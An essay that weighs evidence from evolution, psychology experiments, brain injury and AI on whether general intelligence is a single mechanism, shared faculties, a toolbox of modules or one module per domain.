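# Is general intelligence one capacity or many modules? The evidence from evolution, people, brains and AI

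## What the question asks and four possible answers

General intelligence is the ability to learn and act well in a very wide range of domains, including domains that one's ancestors never met. A domain is a set of tasks with its own subject matter, such as programming or building design. For a machine, the equivalent of a domain its ancestors never met is one that its training did not cover. Humans are the standard example of general intelligence, but psychologists, philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about what makes humans so versatile. Some think the mind relies mostly on one general procedure, whatever the subject. Others think it is made up of specialised parts and is versatile because it has many of them. The dispute is old in psychology, and it now matters to engineers too, because expectations about how machines will acquire human abilities depend partly on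 how humans come to have them.

Writing software, designing buildings, reasoning by analogy and inventing scientific theories show how wide the range of human abilities is. Software engineering, architecture and science are domains, each with its own body of knowledge, while analogy has no subject matter of its own. *Analogy*, by the psychologist Gentner (2025), defines two situations as analogous when their parts are related to one another in the same way, even if the parts themselves look nothing alike. Gentner's *Why We're So Smart* (2003) gives the examples of a dog chasing a cat, a shark chasing a mackerel and a tyre company bidding for an ironworks, which share a pattern of pursuit and very little else.

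People use analogy within the other three abilities. Kepler and Maxwell often used it in physics. *Can a relational mindset boost analogical retrieval?* describes two cases from technology. Claude Shannon's master's thesis applied the structure of Boolean logic to electric circuits, and the design of the Dyson vacuum cleaner borrows from a separator used in sawmills. Research cited in *The Development of Relational Reasoning in South Korean Elementary and Middle-School Students* finds that people use relational reasoning, the broader skill of seeing patterns in seemingly unrelated information, in medicine, engineering, mathematics and writing. So analogy may be better described as a faculty, a mental capacity that people use across many domains. Working memory, the capacity to hold a few items in mind while working on them, may also be a faculty.

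Researchers disagree about whether analogy is one capacity. Gentner reports that some argue analogies about causes need different processes from analogies about shapes or numbers. Defenders of the unified view reply that people draw inferences from all of these in the same pattern. If the unified view is wrong, "analogy" is a name for several narrower skills.

### The range of human learning

Bees inherit the ability to build hives and beavers inherit the urge to dam streams, but neither can learn to do what the other does. A human who has watched both can imagine a dam reinforced inside with honeycomb cells, then learn enough hydraulics to find out whether it would hold. Any theory of general intelligence has to explain this gap between what humans and other animals can learn. An advantage of defining general intelligence by this gap, rather than by a supposed central capability in the brain,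 is that it leaves open whether such a capability exists.

Generality in this sense comes in degrees. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts Deep Blue, a computer that could play only chess, with AlphaGo, which mastered Go using algorithms that also worked for chess and Atari video games. Neither could fetch milk from a shop, but AlphaGo's methods were more general. The supplement recommends judging a system more by how much it can learn than by how much it knows. It illustrates this with two newcomers to a town. One memorises the route to each place she needs, and the other studies the map. The first may well drive her usual routes faster, but the second can find addresses she has never visited, or plan the streets of another town.

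The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and that nobody has a way of counting environments and challenges that would make the informal idea exact. Human intelligence is also not universal. No human plays chess as well as the best programs, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, 2026) argues from such limits that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". The paper is comparing human abilities with the space of all possible tasks, but humans are still plainly more general than other animals, and that difference needs explaining.

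### A versatile species and unequal people

People often confuse the question of what makes humans as a species so versatile with the question of why some people score higher than others on tests of mental ability.

An engineer who wants to know how birds fly studies wings, muscles, feathers and airflow. A pigeon breeder who wants to compare his birds times them and measures their turning circles. He may find that the fast birds also turn tightly, so that a single score for "flying skill" predicts a good deal about each bird. Even if that score is sound, it doesn't explain how a pigeon stays in the air. Wings, for example, are essential to flight but hardly affect the ranking, because every bird in the loft has them.

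People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together. Psychologists call the statistical dimension that best summarises this tendency *g*, the general factor. It describes differences among people, so a mechanism that all healthy people possess to the same degree would not contribute to it, even if that mechanism were what chimpanzees lack. Conversely, something that varies from person to person, such as childhood health, could raise or lower scores on every test without being a mechanism of thought.

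The questions are connected in one way. If a single mechanism handled most of the thinking in every domain, and its quality varied between people, then scores in different domains should correlate. Test scores can therefore count for or against an account of the species, but only on the assumption that the mechanism's quality varies between people.

### Two meanings of "module"

A second confusion concerns the word *module*. Its modern use began with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Fodor had in mind something like a reflex: a device that is fast and automatic, accepts a narrow kind of input, works out of reach of consciousness, and does not use information held elsewhere in the mind, a property he called encapsulation. In a visual illusion, for example, a viewer who has measured two lines and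 knows that they match may still see one as longer. Fodor offered these features as typical marks of a module, present to varying degrees, not as a strict definition. He thought they fitted peripheral systems, such as vision, but not reasoning and decision-making, which can draw on anything a person knows.

Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, use "module" more loosely, to mean a specialised mechanism that evolved because it did a particular job. Barrett and Kurzban compare mental mechanisms with skin, the liver and the aorta, which are all specialised but can't be picked out by a checklist of shared features. By the same reasoning, a mental module might be slow, or open to information from all over the mind. Evolutionary psychologists have proposed modules of this kind for detecting cheats, recognising kin and judging number. Some have argued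 for "massive modularity", the thesis that specialised mechanisms make up most or all of the mind, including reasoning.

The two sides misunderstand each other because they use "modular" in different senses. A critic points out that human reasoning is flexible and uses information of every kind, and concludes that it cannot be modular. An evolutionary psychologist answers that nobody had denied the flexibility. Barrett and Kurzban are right that the critic's inference fails, because a system can lack encapsulation and still be specialised. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022) compare the debate to "Who's on First?", Abbott and Costello's comedy routine about a misunderstanding over a baseball player named Who. They think the confusion arises because the two sides describe the mind at different levels. On their reading, Fodor's criteria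 presuppose a central agent, a "you" that some information reaches and some processes bypass. Evolutionary psychologists describe mechanisms with inputs and outputs, and at that level there is no "you" to bypass, since the self is one more set of mechanisms. Pietraszewski and Wertz would stop using the word "modularity" without a qualifier.

The looser sense may exclude very little. Critics complain, as Pietraszewski and Wertz note, that a claim of functional specialisation applies to everything. If a module is simply a part of a mind specialised for one kind of input or one subtask, nearly everyone can agree that minds contain modules. They can still disagree about how many there are, how narrow they are, and whether a person uses the same ones to write a program and to design a house. On the last question, Barrett and Kurzban note that a mechanism accepts anything in the right format, so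 an old module can come to process material from a domain for which it did not evolve.

A faculty covers a wider range of subjects than a module. Philosophers since antiquity have thought of judgement, for example, as a faculty that applies to both mathematics and politics. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, broke with that tradition around 1800 by proposing separate organs in the brain for music and mathematics.

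### Four answers

The single-mechanism answer, the boldest to the question about the species, is that one general procedure is mainly responsible for ability in every domain. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an online essay, defends a version of it and traces the idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's finding that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has a fairly uniform structure throughout. On this view, a newborn brain contains machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and every significant mental skill is learned. The essay describes the adult mind as complex software built by a general learning mechanism, and that software may well include many specialised parts. Finding a specialised part in an adult brain therefore doesn't by itself show whether it evolved or was learned.

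The shared-faculties answer is that a small set of faculties, used together, serves all domains. Gentner argues that human powers come from a core set rather than being "multiple separate abilities". The core consists of an exceptional capacity to learn by analogy, symbol systems such as language and mathematics, and feedback between the two. Words for relations (*cause*, *barrier*, *prevent*) help children notice and remember patterns they would otherwise miss or forget, and comparing cases teaches them what such words mean. *Essentials of general intelligence* presents an AI designer's version, a model with "a limited number of distinct, yet highly integrated" components. Shared faculties may also sit on top of older, specialized systems. An interview in The MIT Press Reader, *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, describes a "Late System" for general reasoning that appears at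 about age three and seems to be unique to humans. Beneath it are several "Early Systems", which infants share with other animals and which handle specific domains such as cause and effect.

The toolbox answer is that the mind has many parts, each specialised for a subtask, and recombines them to meet each new task. An example from a 2017 online debate about AI is a box of do-it-yourself tools. Its modules are tools such as a saw, a drill and a screwdriver, which each do one narrow thing, rather than separate devices for building wardrobes and chests of drawers. Building a wardrobe takes several of these tools, and the same drill can be used again for shelves. The box can handle most household jobs because its tools together cover most of the steps those jobs require. Large software systems get their range in much the same way.

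The fourth answer, module-per-domain, is that each domain of ability has its own separate machinery. Chemistry would use one mechanism and programming another, with no important parts in common. Hardly anyone defends this view for modern skills, because programming is too recent for evolution to have produced a module for it. The view is useful mainly as a limiting case and as a warning that opponents may take "modular" to mean this.

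The warning applies to *Four Background Claims*, a well-known statement of the case for general intelligence. Nate Soares wrote it in 2015 to set out the premises of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He contrasted general intelligence with the view, which he associated with the economist Robin Hanson, that humans have a collection of "disparate special-purpose modules". He found that view implausible because people readily master domains that were utterly foreign to their ancestors. This is a strong objection to the module-per-domain answer but a much weaker one to the toolbox answer, on which people master foreign domains by putting old tools to new uses. Soares did not embrace the single-mechanism answer either. He wrote that general intelligence "presumably comprises a number of different cognitive faculties and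 the interactions between them", which is the shared-faculties answer in outline.

The difference between shared faculties and a toolbox is one of degree. Both posit several parts, and both allow a part to serve more than one domain. The shared-faculties description fits a mind with five parts that are all active in nearly every difficult task, while the toolbox description fits a mind with five hundred parts, of which programming uses one selection and architecture another. A mind could also have both a few widely used faculties and many narrow tools.

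### What each answer predicts

The answers lead to different expectations about four kinds of evidence. In the table, *transfer* means that training on one task improves performance on another. Transfer is near if the tasks are alike and far if they are not.

| Answer | Test scores | Brain injury | Transfer | Order in which AI abilities arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single mechanism | All correlate, and one common factor accounts for most of the overlap | Damage to the mechanism lowers every ability | Far transfer, if training improves the mechanism itself | Most abilities arrive close together, once engineers find the procedure |
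| Shared faculties | All correlate, with clusters for tests that lean on the same faculty | Loss of one faculty harms many domains in a recognisable way | Far transfer, if training strengthens a faculty | Broad groups of abilities improve as each faculty falls into place |
| Toolbox | Correlations rise with the number of tools that two tests share | Loss of one tool harms a particular subtask wherever it occurs | Mostly near transfer, between tasks with tools in common | Abilities arrive unevenly, and related ones tend to come together |
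| Module per domain | Little or no correlation, unless some outside cause affects all the modules | One domain fails and the others survive | None between domains | Each domain needs separate work, so progress in one is no guide to another |

Positive correlations among tests are strong evidence against only the module-per-domain answer, since the other three all allow for them. Brain injuries can distinguish the answers more clearly, but only if researchers test the patient in enough domains to tell whether the patient has lost a subtask or a whole domain. If an injury left someone unable to rotate shapes in the mind, an examiner who tested only architecture might conclude that the person had lost a capacity specific to architecture.

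Evidence about transfer needs the most careful interpretation. Even a mind with one general procedure would store particular knowledge, and a chess player's memory of positions is of no use in Go. The single-mechanism answer predicts far transfer when the procedure changes, but a year of chess may change only the stock of remembered positions. Research on analogy shows a similar gap between having a faculty and using it. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015) in which people had to argue persuasively about a situation that paralleled the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent of participants recalled the film and used it. When the surface resemblance was low, 30 per cent did. Everyone in the study could presumably reason by analogy, yet most failed to recall the film when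 the surface resemblance was low. A failure of far transfer is therefore compatible with a shared faculty if the fault lies in retrieval from memory.

Predictions about AI also assume that machines will resemble human minds in the relevant respect. Engineers might build a toolbox even if evolution produced a single mechanism, or the other way round. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), which rejects general intelligence as a unified capacity, predicts that AI systems will perform at superhuman levels in some domains and subhuman levels in others, and will make errors that few humans would make. That profile would fit the toolbox answer as an account of those machines, but using it as evidence about people would require a further argument that machines and people solve problems in the same way.

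## The argument from abilities that evolution never selected for

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, came to doubt that it could explain the human mind. Natural selection favours a trait only if it helps its owners survive and reproduce at the time. In his 1870 essay *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, Wallace asked how natural selection could have produced the "abstract notions of form and number" behind geometry and arithmetic, when early humans had no use for either.

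Wallace based his argument partly on skulls. His figures put the brains of the peoples he called "savages", many of them foragers, at no less than five-sixths the size of European brains, and those of great apes at barely a third of the human size. Like most scientists of the time, he took brain size as a measure of mental power. He also believed that foragers' lives required little more thought than an animal's, and he compared their shelters with the work of beavers and the sleeping places of orang-utans. It therefore seemed to him that foragers had a far better brain than they needed, "an organ that seems prepared in advance" for civilisation. He concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders had guided that of the London dray-horse.

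The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, takes the puzzle seriously but thinks evolution can solve it. Part of the puzzle arises because Wallace badly underrated foragers. Pinker quotes an anthropologist's account of how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burn old termite nest at the entrance, because it burns slowly and gives off thick smoke, then look for smoke rising from the other exits and seal them with earth. On one hunt, after the hunters had dug several holes without finding the armadillo, a man knotted the end of a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened at the surface for the knot. He laid the vine along the ground to check the distance, and they found the armadillo at the next attempt. The hunt required knowledge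 of animals, fire and geometry, and the hunters improvised some of the method.

Wallace also assumed that natural selection could never equip a species beyond its current needs. But an organ can often do more than it evolved to do. Hands that evolved for climbing and making tools can play the piano. Wallace saw the human hand as another sign of preparation, though he emphasized it less. One early reviewer asked whether every species that gave rise to a higher one must have had capacities beyond what it had achieved.

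Neither correction fully explains why people can do algebra. Reasoning about algebra is quite different from reasoning about armadillos, and being good at algebra never helped foragers raise more children.

### The modern version

Two writers at MIRI have turned Wallace's puzzle into an argument for general intelligence, as part of their thinking about the future of AI. Soares wrote only one sentence about domains foreign to human ancestors, but Rob Bensinger has made the case more fully. In a 2017 online debate, he argued that human ancestors were never selected for theoretical physics, chemistry or computer science, and that skill in these subjects was a side effect of selection for other capacities. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which he wrote for MIRI in 2023, describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics or category theory, a very abstract branch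 of mathematics, although they evolved under "literally zero selection pressure" to solve such problems. In his view, evolution happened to solve other problems in a way that also made all the sciences possible at once.

The argument has four steps:

1. Complex inherited machinery that is specialised for a job takes many generations of natural selection for that job.
2. Programming, formal science and engineered building are too recent for such selection, or too few people practised them.
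3. People master these domains all the same.
4. The inherited machinery they use must therefore have evolved for other jobs, and the new domains share it.

The first step rests on how selection works. A complex mechanism has many parts that must work together, so it needs many genetic changes, and some of these are useful only once others have spread. Selection can build such a thing only if the same need keeps arising, generation after generation. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, traces a paradox from this requirement to the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They asked how selection, which depends on recurring conditions, could produce a mechanism for dealing with unique situations. (They also doubt that a wholly general mechanism could evolve, which is a separate argument.)

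The word "inherited" is important, because the argument has no bearing on specialised machinery that a programmer acquires through practice.

### Counting the generations

At 25 years to a generation, people have been programming electronic computers for about 3 generations and writing for about 200. They have been doing experimental science and calculating how much load a beam can bear since around Galileo's time, about 16 generations ago. MIRI dates the genus *Homo* to 2.8 million years ago, which is 112,000 generations.

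A simple model shows how far selection could spread a genetic variant in these periods. Suppose that one person in a hundred carries the variant, and that carriers leave 5 per cent more surviving children than non-carriers, which is a large advantage. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1/99 and grows by 5 per cent in each generation, so after *n* generations it is 1.05ⁿ/99. After three generations, the share of carriers would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. It would take about 190 generations to reach 99 per cent.

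For programming, then, the second step is as safe as a claim about evolution can be. It is less certain for writing. Two hundred generations would be long enough for one genetic variant, or even several, to spread if people with a talent for reading had more children throughout. But few people could read for most of that time, so a talent for reading could have made no difference to most of the ancestors of anyone now alive.

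Selection has changed people within a few hundred generations. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but many people whose ancestors kept dairy animals retain it as adults. Pinker accepts that local populations have adapted to sunlight, diet and disease, but judges these changes small compared with what technology has made possible. The change behind milk digestion is genetically modest, since it keeps the body producing an enzyme that every infant already has. Recent selection might similarly have increased how long people can concentrate. That would help with carpentry as well as reading, and it would not amount to separate machinery for reading.

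### How the four abilities fare

The argument applies to the four abilities unequally, because some of them have plausible ancestral forms.

| Ability | Time available for selection | Possible ancestral form | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | About 3 generations | Planning long sequences of actions, as in toolmaking | Yes, almost without qualification |
| Inventing scientific theories | About 16 generations of experimental science | Working out hidden causes, as hunters do | To the formal and mathematical part |
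| Designing buildings | About 16 generations of calculating loads, but far longer for shelters | Building shelters | To plans and calculations |
| Reasoning by analogy | No known starting date | Comparing relations between things | No, since selection may have favoured it directly |

The armadillo hunters tested their idea about where the animal lay. People were probably doing this kind of thing long before there were laboratories, so selection may have favoured some of what a scientist does, though it cannot have favoured skill with differential equations. Shelter-building is also old, as Wallace's comparison with beavers and apes implies. Human shelters range from igloos to palm-leaf huts, so people must learn much of how to build them, but they could still inherit a disposition to build. An architect may use that disposition when arranging rooms and some other ability when working out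 whether the roof will stand.

Analogy doesn't fit this argument. Koenigshofer argues that general intelligence is an adaptation to abstract relations that were familiar throughout human evolution, not to novelty. One way to understand this is that the relation of cause to effect stays the same across generations even as particular causes change. Selection could therefore have favoured people who noticed that relation wherever it occurred. If so, analogy may be the older ability that programming and science rely on.

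### How well people master new domains

The third step needs some qualification too. Pinker begins his answer to Wallace by noting that abstract reasoning does not come easily to people. In most times and places they have counted "one", "two" and "many", and estimated anything larger. Their untaught ideas about motion are closer to the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out, than to Newton's laws. Even so, a few people invented the modern sciences, and Pinker holds that everyone can learn them.

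*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, argues that people solve many problems when the problems come in formats that suit human learning. They would probably be hopeless at predicting what a complicated computing machine would do if it were picked at random from all the possible ones. Programming languages, blueprints and textbooks are human inventions, and their inventors kept what other people could follow. A list of new domains that people have mastered is therefore a biased sample, because it leaves out whatever nobody could make sense of. This is a good objection to calling human intelligence universal, but the argument here requires only that people do well in several domains their ancestors never met, which they plainly do.

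### What the argument rules out

Even if every premise is true, the new domains might not share machinery. Programming might use the machinery that evolved for language, architecture the machinery for navigation, and chemistry the machinery for handling objects. Each modern domain would then rely on a different old module.

The number of domains makes this very unlikely. In an essay for MIRI, Bensinger mentions "millions of wildly novel tasks", and people keep inventing new ones. If there are more new domains than old modules, some modules must serve several domains, so the module-per-domain answer can't describe the machinery we inherited. This doesn't show that any part serves *every* domain, so it doesn't establish the single-mechanism answer. Shared faculties and a toolbox both remain possible.

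The comparison with a do-it-yourself toolbox was a reply to Bensinger in the 2017 debate, but MIRI's own literature gives it some support. Soares recommends Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár's *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010) as further reading on his claim. Salamon and colleagues observe that people see and navigate very well but struggle with long mental arithmetic. They suggest that people use abilities they have to imitate ones they lack, for instance by picturing an abstract idea. They infer that specific abilities evolve more easily than general-purpose thinking, and that many specific abilities together can approximate general intelligence.

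Their observation has other explanations. People practise seeing from birth, for most of their waking hours, but few practise long multiplication for more than a year or two at school, so a single learning mechanism would also produce some of this unevenness. Bensinger attributes poor mental arithmetic partly to the limits of working memory, which may be a shared faculty. Each of the three remaining answers can therefore account for poor mental arithmetic.

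### Old reasoning put to new uses

If the mind does consist largely of specialised parts, we need to explain how they came to serve mathematics and law. Pinker's explanation starts with food. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of some other organism, and most organisms have evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Other predators need many generations to evolve a way round a new defence, but people can often devise one within their lifetimes, such as a trap or a way to remove the poison, and the prey cannot evolve a counter-measure in time. Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of life the "cognitive niche".

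Pinker thinks the parts that make it possible are fairly specialised. They include intuitive theories of objects and forces, places and paths, living things, and other people's beliefs and desires. Cooperation and language evolved alongside them, and each made the others more valuable. Someone who explains to a friend how a trap works shares useful knowledge and still has it. Learning such skills takes a long time. Pinker cites data on hunter-gatherers in which men consume more calories than they produce until age 18 and reach their peak output at 32.

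Language also offers a clue to how people extend these skills. English speakers use the same words for abstract changes as for movement. A messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance goes to Fred, and a traffic light goes from green to red. They extend the word "force" in the same way when they say that Rose forced a door to open, forced Sadie to leave, or forced herself to leave.

Pinker thinks that when we use words for space and force to talk about possession and social influence, their logic carries over too. If a parcel moves from one house to another, it is now at the second house and was not there before. Likewise, if Michael gives Lisa the parcel, it is now hers and was not before. We can also infer what would have happened without a force. If nobody had pushed the door, it would have stayed shut, and if Michael had not made Lisa be polite to Sam, she would not have been.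 Position in space works like the value of a variable, and force works like the cause of a change. Pinker regards these as the basic elements of scientific thinking. They are also basic to programming, since a program stores values and specifies what changes them.

Pinker recognises that speakers might have learned all these phrases by heart. In reply, he cites children's mistakes that no adult could have taught them, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", which uses a word for place to refer to time. He also mentions experiments in which simple spatial reasoning interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession. The experiments are better evidence than the phrases, because interference suggests that the two tasks use the same mental machinery. But time and possession were part of life long before science, and the experiments do not show that a chemist relies on spatial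 machinery to think about chemistry.

Pinker's examples from education are more relevant. Chemistry students have to stop thinking of a substance as having an essence and instead picture tiny objects with connectors. Biology students have to think about living things as they would about tools, with a structure and a function. On this account, different sciences draw on different old parts of the mind, as the toolbox answer predicts. But all of them also rely on drawing parallels between unlike subjects and combining simple ideas into complex ones. These two abilities look like shared faculties, and the first is close to what Gentner calls analogy.

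Other accounts give a smaller role to inherited theories of the world. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* attributes reading, writing and mathematics to small changes in social tolerance, attention, working memory and control over one's actions, and to the rich learning environments that people build. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that advanced human cognition arose from selection for passing on know-how among foragers. Both accounts differ from Pinker's on what the older capacities originally did, and both are compatible with the argument from new abilities.

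### A brain with spare parts

Hanson's account of how an evolved brain could be general starts from the chemistry of single-celled organisms. Such an organism must make all its materials from whatever it finds around it, using enzymes that each promote a particular reaction. Some organisms can do this in many more environments than others, mainly because they have a large library of enzymes. They devote resources to making far more enzymes than they need in any one place.

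The surplus also makes new abilities easier to evolve. Hanson illustrates this with logic gates, simple devices that each turn two on-or-off signals into one. His example has four input lines, four output lines and sixteen gates between them. Four gates, he says, would be enough to produce every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, but a four-gate circuit is very hard to improve by random changes because most changes ruin a circuit with no gates to spare. With sixteen gates, many changes do no harm, so they can accumulate, and some leave the circuit one change away from doing something new.

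Hanson overstates what four gates can do. Each of the 16 possible inputs can map to any of 16 outputs, so there are 16¹⁶ possible mappings, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Even a generous count gives fewer than 10¹⁶ ways to choose and connect four gates, so four gates can't produce most of these mappings. His point about spare capacity still holds for the simpler mappings they can produce.

Hanson suggests that the human brain may resemble the library of enzymes, with a very large stock of mental modules that can connect in many ways and some simple method of searching for combinations that work. Evolution does part of the searching, each person does more while learning, and culture does the rest as people copy one another's practices. A programmer's skill would be a new combination of old modules. Not every part of the body need work this way, and he notes that the human skeleton has no stock of extra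 bones for new uses.

Hanson points out that people use less of the brain as they get better at a task, and that losing even half the brain may not greatly reduce what someone can do. Both observations fit his account, but they also fit a single general learner, which might rebuild lost skills in whatever tissue remained.

A version of Wallace's objection also applies to Hanson's account. Selection cannot preserve a part that uses up resources just because it will be useful in ten thousand years. The spare modules must have been useful enough at the time to justify the resources they used, as a microbe's extra enzymes are if its surroundings change often. Human ancestors may have lived in sufficiently varied conditions, but Hanson's comparison doesn't show that they did. His proposal also depends as much on the method of searching for useful combinations of modules as on the modules themselves.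 If one method can find useful combinations for both hunting and algebra, then at least one part of the toolbox is general.

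## Arguments that no general mechanism can exist, and the replies

Any general method for combining old modules would itself have had to evolve. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that natural selection could have favoured such a method only inside a mind already full of specialised mechanisms. They think specialised mechanisms usually outperform general ones. They also make the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive and reproducing.

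Their case for specialists begins with biology. Vervet monkeys have a different alarm call for each of their three main predators. They climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand on their hind legs to search the grass for a snake. A single call would be less useful because the listeners wouldn't know which response to make. Organs are specialized too. The heart pumps blood, the liver removes poisons, and neither can do the other's job.

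The stronger claim starts from the premise that learning by trial and error requires a way to recognise errors. In evolution, the final test is how many descendants a person leaves, but behaviour that helps in one part of life does harm in another. Suppose a woman in a foraging band somehow learned to avoid sex with her relatives. If she generalised the lesson and avoided them altogether, she would lose the benefits of helping them. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind needs a separate mechanism wherever the standards of success are too different to compare.

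A general learner would also need to know things that nobody can observe in one lifetime. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when *C* < *rB*, where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring. The term *r* is how closely the two are related, which is ½ for full siblings. If a woman's help would be worth 4 units to her brother, selection favours giving it when it costs her less than 2. But selection also favours a brother who presses for help whenever it costs her less than 8, and a mother who encourages it whenever it costs her less than 4. The woman cannot observe that her threshold should be 2, and her family will try to teach her a higher one. Selection can arrive at the rule because the effects of different behaviour on numbers of offspring add up over thousands of generations.

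The last difficulty is the number of possibilities. If a person could take any of ten actions at each of ten steps, there would be ten billion sequences to consider. Checking them all at one per second would take more than 300 years. A learner with no prior idea of what is relevant could not finish checking in time to escape a predator.

### Inherited goals and general methods

These are good arguments against a blank slate, but few defenders of general intelligence need one. The psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that humans could not have evolved as "nothing but general-purpose problem solvers". They propose that evolution supplied the goals but left open much of how to reach them. For example, a hungry child can cry for a parent, copy someone who has found food, stumble on a new source or make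 a plan. Hunger narrows the child's choices, and its disappearance shows the child that one of them worked, even if the child has no idea what hunger is for.

A satellite navigation system similarly uses one method to find routes to any number of destinations. People could have dozens of inherited goals, each with its own standard of success, and still pursue them with the same reasoning. Inherited goals also solve part of the problem about lifetimes. An inherited distaste for sex with siblings saves people from having to work out for themselves a lesson that took many generations.

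The reply deals less fully with the number of possibilities. Hunger rules out many actions but still leaves an enormous number of ways to look for food. A learner also needs some expectations about which actions are likely to work. These might be narrow, such as a readiness to fear snakes, or very broad, such as expecting that what worked yesterday will work today.

Whether specialists outperform generalists also depends on circumstances. The philosophers Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, point out that what selection favors depends on how variable the surroundings are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how many resources it takes to build a mechanism that can tell situations apart. A general mechanism can do better if conditions change quickly. They also reject the assumption that each job has its own device. Feathers evolved to regulate body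 temperature and later served for flight and display. Depth perception, which looks like a single job, uses several partly separate mechanisms.

Even if mental faculties are specialised like organs, some could still be general. A heart is highly specialised for pumping blood, but running, digging and giving birth all depend on it. Working memory could likewise be specialised for holding information of any kind.

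Cosmides and Tooby suggest that people play chess and program computers using "a wide and somewhat idiosyncratic array of mechanisms", rather than a separate module for every modern skill. This toolbox answer follows the psychologist William James, who argued in 1890 that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts.

### Catching cheats

The main experimental support for specialised reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby give a version about travel in Massachusetts, with the rule "If a person goes into Boston, then that person takes the subway." Each of four cards represents one person, with their destination on one side and their means of transport on the other. The visible sides read *Boston*, *Arlington*, *subway* and *cab*. Participants must pick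 only the cards they need to turn over to find out whether anyone has broken the rule.

The right answer is *Boston* and *cab*, because the person who went to Boston may not have taken the subway, and the person who took a cab may have gone to Boston. Choosing *subway* is a tempting mistake, since someone who took the subway to Arlington has not broken the rule. Generally, fewer than 25 per cent of people get such puzzles right, even when the subject is familiar, and training in logic helps very little.

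People do much better when the rule describes a social contract, in which a person may take a benefit only after meeting a requirement. One such rule is "If a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his chest." Between 65 and 80 per cent of people correctly check the man eating cassava and the man with no tattoo, even though the rule is unfamiliar to them. Researchers have found the effect in the United States, several European countries and Hong Kong, and among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

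Cosmides and Tooby tested whether social subjects help people to think logically by reversing the order of the rule, as in "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10." Logic requires checking anyone who gave a watch and anyone who did not get $10, because those cards could show the rule to be false. Participants looking for cheats instead checked whoever got the $10 and whoever kept the watch. Those cards were logically wrong, but they would expose a person who took the money without giving up the watch. The advantage on social rules also disappeared when the violations were innocent mistakes or when people had to look for altruists.

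Critics of this interpretation offer explanations that need no cheat-detecting module. In 1985 the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn general rules about permission, which cover safety regulations and official forms as well as bargains. Cosmides and Tooby reply that this cannot explain why performance falls when a violation is only a mistake. Fodor objected in 2000 that the two kinds of puzzle set different tasks. The Boston rule is a claim about what people do, which might be false, while the cassava rule is a demand, which people can break without making it false. Finding who has broken a demand may be easier than testing a claim, whether or not cheating is involved.

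In *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (1995), Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued instead that people choose the cards that seem relevant to them. When they made the combination that breaks the rule easy to think of, more than half of participants solved some versions that involved no social contract. People can therefore do well on the task without detecting cheats.

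The experiments are good evidence that people don't reason with formal logic alone, whatever the subject, but much weaker evidence for an inherited module. Anyone who understands a bargain knows that a cheat takes the benefit without giving what was agreed in return, and participants looking for cheats could use that knowledge to choose the cards. Results from many cultures make an inherited mechanism more plausible, but people trade favours in every known society, so everyone also has a chance to learn about cheating.

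The harder puzzles may involve something more general. Chiappe and MacDonald cite two studies of university students in which scores on various reasoning problems, including Wason's, had correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 with *g*. These correlations are modest, and even the highest accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in scores. Still, they are consistent with people using quick, specialised reasoning in familiar social situations and a broader ability when they have to ignore what a rule is about and consider its form.

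### How selection could prepare a species for new problems

Chiappe and MacDonald think the broader ability evolved because the ancestral world kept changing. Pollen from Europe shows repeated shifts between dense forest and cold, dry grassland over the past million years, some of them within decades. The largest increases in human brain size coincided with the largest swings in climate. A species that relied on fixed responses to one habitat would have suffered each time that habitat disappeared. These shifts are evidence against the idea of a long, uniform Stone Age, but the timing doesn't prove that unstable climates caused larger brains, since other things were changing too.

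They find further support in how people acquire skills. In a 1988 study, the psychologist Phillip Ackerman found that differences in general ability mattered most when people were new to a task. The effect of these differences disappeared with enough practice, as long as the rules of the task stayed much the same. We would expect this if general intelligence helps people work out what to do before they have a routine.

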